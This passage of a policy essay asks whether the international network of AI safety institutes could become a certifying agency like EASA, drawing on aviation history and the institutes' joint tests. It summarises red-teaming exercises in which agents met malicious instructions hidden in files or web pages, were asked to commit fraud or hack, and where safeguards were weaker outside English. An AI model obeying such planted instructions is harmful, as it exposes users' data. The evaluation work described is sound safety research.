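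The administration does accept looser cooperation, and the American institute remains in the Network. The United States endorsed the Indian summit's declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that the administration may support voluntary, non-binding arrangements. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". It also reports talks with allies about responding together to some security threats.

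American policy could change with the next president. The United States launched the Network in 2024, under the previous president. But the possibility of such changes makes a binding agency harder to create, because other countries would have to trust that a later administration would not withdraw. A formal treaty would also need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

Britain says less about an international body. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Britain's foreign secretary told the same Security Council meeting that governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and that only regulation would secure the technology's full benefits. The Cabinet Office's announcement in October was about powers for the British government itself. The government also coordinates the Network and has signed the Council of Europe's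 treaty on AI. So Britain is seeking stronger powers at home, but the cooperation it seeks abroad is voluntary and doesn't commit it to sharing those powers.

Other governments are more supportive of international AI oversight. In September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, while the United States abstained (Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*).

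China, which is outside the Network, also speaks in favour of international governance. It is not opposed to oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governing it, meant to let every country take part, according to a UN transcript. That model differs from a network of ten members that might one day admit China as an associate. It is unclear how much oversight China would accept in practice. Xinhua's account of its ambassador's speech to the Security Council mentions solidarity and equal weight for development and safety, but does not mention inspections of Chinese companies.

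European aviation did not need every major power to take part, because aircraft from elsewhere still needed European approval before a European airline could fly them. AI is different. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of the most advanced models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If he is right, an agency without China or the United States would leave its members exposed to much of the danger.

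### A binding core in Europe

A voluntary network could still contain a smaller core with binding rules, as the JAA did when EASA began. The EU AI Office is the obvious candidate. Unlike the British institute, it can investigate companies that may have broken the rules. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, fine their providers, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Because the office is part of the Commission, *Meroni* doesn't limit it the way it limits a separate agency like EASA.

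These rules reach American companies that offer their models in Europe. The companies have reason to comply because, by Kratsios's own figures, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. But a company can keep a model out of Europe and go on using it at home. Withdrawing an aircraft's certificate keeps it out of European skies, but someone elsewhere could still use an AI model withdrawn from the European market to attack a European hospital.

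The office was also short of technical experience. According to *Looking ahead*, it had not yet run any technical evaluations by March 2025, while the British institute had evaluated 16 models. That alone would be a good reason for the two to cooperate.

This option keeps EASA as a model for Europe, but it doesn't show that the Network could become a similar agency. The Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, ten months before the Network first met, and the office's powers come from EU law. In aviation, the voluntary JAA came first, and its codes became EASA's rules. The Network could still supply the office with test methods, as the JAA supplied EASA with codes.

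### Handing over tasks voluntarily

States could also keep their powers in principle and transfer particular tasks when it suits them. The EU's 2018 aviation regulation lets a member state ask EASA, or another member state, to take over certification and oversight work. Whoever accepts the task becomes responsible for it. The European Commission had proposed this in 2015 as a way to share scarce experts. Of the member states and organisations that answered the Commission's survey, 63% thought some national authorities lacked the money or staff for their oversight duties.

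Many members of the Network have the same problem. A country with a small institute could ask the British one to evaluate a model for it, and *Looking ahead* already suggests that Britain and the EU should agree on who evaluates which systems. The country would give up little sovereignty, since it could still decide what to do with the results.

But an EU state that hands over its oversight knows that the same rules will apply and that the same court can review the outcome, whereas a member of the Network would have neither assurance. The offer would also appeal least to the United States, which has its own experts and most of the companies. Outside a union, voluntary transfer is more like buying a service than creating an agency. It could ease a shortage of testers, but it would do little to address the sovereignty objection.

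### Recognition between separate regulators

The arrangement that best fits current American policy is the aviation safety agreement that the United States and the EU signed in 2008, which took effect in 2011. Under it, each side keeps its own laws, regulators and certificates.

When Boeing designs an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) carries out the full certification. EASA then *validates* the result. It concentrates on matters such as new technology and differences between American and European requirements, accepts the FAA's findings on most of the rest, and issues its own certificate. The roles are reversed for an Airbus design. Each side accepts the other's approval of some simpler parts and changes without further review. Joint boards oversee the arrangement, and the two regulators check each other's systems to maintain confidence.

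Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, tested that confidence. They killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. The FAA had certified the aircraft, leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, and EASA had validated the certificate. After the second crash, EASA suspended flights a day before the FAA did. It then reviewed the design itself, flew its own tests and set its own conditions for the aircraft's return. It let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did, and said it would examine American designs more closely in future.

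The agreement survived, and in June 2026 the two regulators pledged to cooperate at all levels under it and to exchange more information on safety oversight, according to the FAA (2026). But EASA could protect European passengers in 2019 only because it had kept its own engineers and the legal power to ground an aircraft that the FAA still allowed to fly. An AI institute that relied on a foreign evaluation would need similar expertise and legal power in case the evaluation was wrong. Among the Network's European members, these are split between Britain, which has the testers, and the EU, which has the powers.

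Recognition would not require the United States to accept a supranational body, and it fits what some companies have asked for. At the Security Council, Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models, and Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, as Xinhua reported.

The US–EU aviation agreement connects two regulators that both issue compulsory approvals, whereas the American AI institute issues none. The EU could accept the institute's test results as evidence under the AI Act, but the US has no approval that European tests could count towards in return. If Congress made testing compulsory, as Amodei proposes, each side could accept the other's results. This arrangement would resemble the aviation agreement rather than the path from the JAA to EASA, because neither regulator would have to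 transfer its powers to a common agency.

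## Whether AI testing is settled and narrow enough to certify

Recognising another country's test makes sense only if the test shows something worth relying on. Aviation authorities certify one design, to be flown within stated limits, against a code that engineers have revised for decades in response to accident investigations. A manufacturer needs approval to change the design. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limits. The same model can draft letters, write software and operate other programs. Its developer may alter it after release, and customers may connect it to tools nobody considered during testing. There is also no agreement on what score would be good enough.

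### One failure in a billion hours

Under requirement 25.1309 of the JAA's code for large aeroplanes, the worse the effects of a failure would be, the less likely the failure must be. The JAA's guidance to the requirement, *System Design and Analysis*, states that any failure in the worst category, meaning one that would prevent the aeroplane from flying on and landing safely, should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

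The JAA started from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Faults in the aeroplane's systems accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and new designs were to do no worse. The JAA then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible failures of this kind and shared the risk equally among them:

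10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Nobody can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers estimate how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that several fail together. They must also assume that any single part could fail, however unlikely, and show that the aeroplane would survive. EASA's guidance kept the billion-hour figure, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024).

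By comparison, in the test of AI agents that the Network published in July 2025, members gave two agents 156 tasks in each language (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other about 23%.

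A regulator can't decide from those figures whether to allow either model. The members set no pass mark and had no accident record to base one on. The results also have no measure of use comparable to flight hours, so they don't show how often an agent would leak a password in a year of ordinary use. The pass rate mixes different things, because an agent passes if it refuses a malicious request but fails if it refuses a harmless one. The French team found the overall rate extremely difficult to interpret.

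An agent can even pass a safety test because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found that malicious instructions hidden in harmless tasks worked less well in Farsi than in English, probably because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

Another difference from AI testing is that the aviation code is public. A manufacturer can read it before designing anything and can appeal if EASA misapplies it. AI tests lose value once they are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. The Canadian institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, wants evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust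 their results, but would let them withhold details that might help someone build a weapon. A company that failed a secret test would find it hard to contest the result.

Keeping tests secret may not fully solve the problem of companies training for them either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies respond to published scores. Keeping benchmarks private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. The simulation is meant to suggest hypotheses and doesn't predict what real companies would do.

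Aviation's numbers are less rigorous than they look, though. The JAA itself called the assumption of 100 failures arbitrary, and said the method did not directly apply to software because nobody can tell how many errors remain in a finished program. Authorities rely instead on standards for how developers write and check the code. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, explains why the probability rule does not cover some evacuation equipment. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for their probability to be determined, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

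An AI agency could therefore begin by checking how a company builds and tests its models, without requiring a failure rate. But engineers can trace aircraft software back to written requirements, line by line if necessary, whereas a language model gets most of its behaviour from training, and nobody can trace that behaviour to requirements in the same way. Aviation's treatment of software reduces what AI testing must achieve before an agency can certify models, but it does not show that AI testing has achieved it.

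### What the joint tests found

The Network has run three joint exercises to find out whether its members can test alike.

| Published | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Fourteen in one test | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Ten | Harmful requests, attempts to bypass safeguards, hacking |
| July 2025 | Unnamed | Nine | Agents facing fraud, data leaks and hacking tasks |

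In a pilot test described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems. Singapore measured 89.9% correct, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how long those answers could be. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

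The reading test produced a wider gap, with scores of 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, but no team had made a mistake. If the pass mark had been 80, the model would have passed only the American test. The members concluded that small differences in method can have large effects, and discussed registering their plans before testing.

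In the second exercise, Singapore ran the main tests and the other members checked the answers in languages their staff knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. An AI judge graded the answers first, and human reviewers often corrected it, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also occasionally changed their own verdicts when they saw the same prompt again.

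The members agreed on prompts for the hacking tests in advance this time, which saved them work afterwards. But the summary, International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warns readers not to take the results as a sign that any system is safe or appropriate for release, which is the assurance a type certificate is meant to give.

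The third exercise was harder. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI judges disagreed with humans in about 23% and 28% of cases. The humans also disagreed with each other, and could not always settle questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. These disputes are about what counts as safe, so better code would not resolve them.

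The hacking part went better. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same two sets of exercises on two models and varied the settings. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of exercises mattered most. On one set, however, Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may have been too low.

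Institutes can evidently get comparable results when they share code and settings and the task has a checkable answer. The evidence is still thin. Most of the models had public weights, so the institutes could test them without any company's permission, and the United States was not listed as a participant in the third exercise.

### What a certificate for an agent would cover

When members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had still not resolved many questions about how to test agents. An agent's behaviour depends on both the model and its *scaffolding*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, so a test result for one combination may not hold for another. The AI Security Institute had written in February that there was no settled practice for testing whole AI systems.

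Members published papers on some of these questions around the July meeting. As the AI Security Institute summarises them, Singapore's paper recommends building realistic environments and measuring how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. The French paper recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out what decision the test will inform. Singapore and South Korea had already run some realistic tests together, checking whether agents could complete everyday multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

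In aviation, an engine and the aircraft that uses it have separate type certificates. An AI agency could likewise approve models and leave the systems built on them to someone else. But an engine goes into a few types of aircraft, whereas thousands of businesses can build agents on one model.

### Security, which EASA mostly leaves to states

EASA's remit also excludes much of what worries AI institutes most. EASA has no authority over aircraft while they carry out military, customs, police, firefighting, coastguard or similar work for a state. The European Defence Agency attributes the exemption to national sovereignty. According to the Council of the EU, states may choose to apply the EU's rules to such aircraft. The JAA's probability guidance calls for designers to allow for ice, lightning and baggage fires, but not for sabotage.

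AI institutes spend much of their effort on deliberate misuse of AI. The Network's list of sensitive subjects includes cybersecurity, chemical and biological capabilities, and software research. Even if an AI agency copied EASA's exemption and ignored military uses of AI, testing whether commercial models can help make a biological weapon would still produce information that governments want to keep secret.

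European military aviation may be a closer precedent. Each country had its own airworthiness rules, so in 2008 defence ministers set up a forum to harmonise them. *Harmonising and standardising military airworthiness in Europe* credits the forum and its common requirements with making national rules much more alike. Yet each country remains responsible for its own military aircraft. Where security was at stake, the governments that created EASA stopped at roughly the JAA's stage. They have since found ways to share secrets. In January 2025 EASA and OCCAR, a European organisation for joint arms programmes, signed an agreement to exchange classified information, as Avionews' *EASA signs agreement with military defence group OCCAR* reports.

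### Thirty-three years

European authorities took 33 years from when they first cooperated to set up a working agency. At that pace, the Network, which began in 2024, would have one in 2057.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there is far less time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that its authors all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate of 27 November 2026, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040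 for full automation.

The aviation precedent is too slow on both the AI Futures Project's forecast and Erdil's. On the first, the Network would be about three years old when the most important decisions arrived. At that age, the aviation authorities had not yet brought their code of definitions into force. On Erdil's median, the Network would be 16 years old, and the aviation authorities at that age were still four years from signing the Cyprus Arrangements.

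The 33 years overstate the delay, however, because nobody was trying to create an agency for most of that time. EASA began work three years after the Commission proposed it, with the JAA's codes ready to adopt. If AI institutes had settled tests, a determined group of governments might also be able to create an agency in a few years. But AI tests go out of date much faster than aircraft rules. The members acknowledged that two of their three pilot benchmarks were probably already so easy that they couldn't distinguish between leading models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, which would leave most AI tests useless long before their first revision.

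### Starting with one risk

The JAA also began with only large aeroplanes and engines and added pilot licensing much later. A common AI regime could likewise start with a single risk and leave the rest to national governments.

Cyber capability is a good candidate. In many hacking tasks the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, so software can check whether it succeeded, and reviewers in ten countries don't have to agree on what counts as harmful. The third exercise suggests that results don't depend heavily on small changes in the setup. Members would still need to agree on a set of tasks, keep replacing it, and decide what should follow from a high score. A model that hacks well isn't defective, so the result would probably be a list of required precautions rather than a certificate of safety.

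But cyber capability is among the subjects governments guard most closely. Members could share results on fraud and everyday data leaks more freely because these are less sensitive, but their reviewers disagreed about what was safe in those tests. None of the risks tested so far is both easy to score and easy to share. I still expect cyber to be the better place to start, because institutes could agree on the method and exchange only a summary of the results.

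An urgent threat might shorten the path further, but it seems more likely to make governments act separately at first. A common test could still help them reach the same decision. Aviation gives little evidence that emergencies shorten the path, since EASA came out of the single market, not an emergency. EASA responded quickly to the 737 MAX crashes with staff and powers it already had, and the powers over AI companies that Britain proposed in October 2026 were national.

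### Leaving the Network without powers

There is also a case for the Network never becoming an agency. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described its members as technical organisations. Companies voluntarily let some institutes test unreleased models, and they might share less if the results could be used against them. The institutes might become less candid too. Singapore published its mistaken score alongside the correction. If the first score had kept a product off the market, publishing both would have invited a lawsuit.

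The joint exercises support this argument only in part. The institutes admitted errors freely but were less open about the companies. In the second exercise they did not say which model had produced which result, and in the third they did not name the models. The exercises also show little about voluntary access, since most of the models were already public.

A body with legal powers can also do scientific work. The EU AI Office is a regulator, and it was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This shows that a regulator can cooperate with other institutes, but not that a company would volunteer an unreleased model to its regulator.

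Other industries don't depend on companies volunteering. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined nine auditing regimes, most of them American, from aircraft certification to medical software. Public bodies were more involved where third parties could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, and checking a company's claims was expensive or required sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies helped design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. The study recommends guaranteed access to AI models for public bodies, which might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States. It did not measure whether the regimes worked, so it shows how governments usually handle such risks without showing that this is the best approach. Dave and colleagues likewise credit mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident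 reporting with keeping information reliable in aviation and clinical trials.

Regulation may still reduce candour somewhat, because it tends to make dealings with industry more formal, as it did under EASA. Aviation limits this loss by keeping accident investigators separate from the regulators who enforce the rules. The Network could be similarly separate from enforcement, developing tests and publishing its mistakes while national regulators require companies to take the tests. This would preserve most of what supporters of the scientific view want to protect, except the hope that companies will keep granting access voluntarily.
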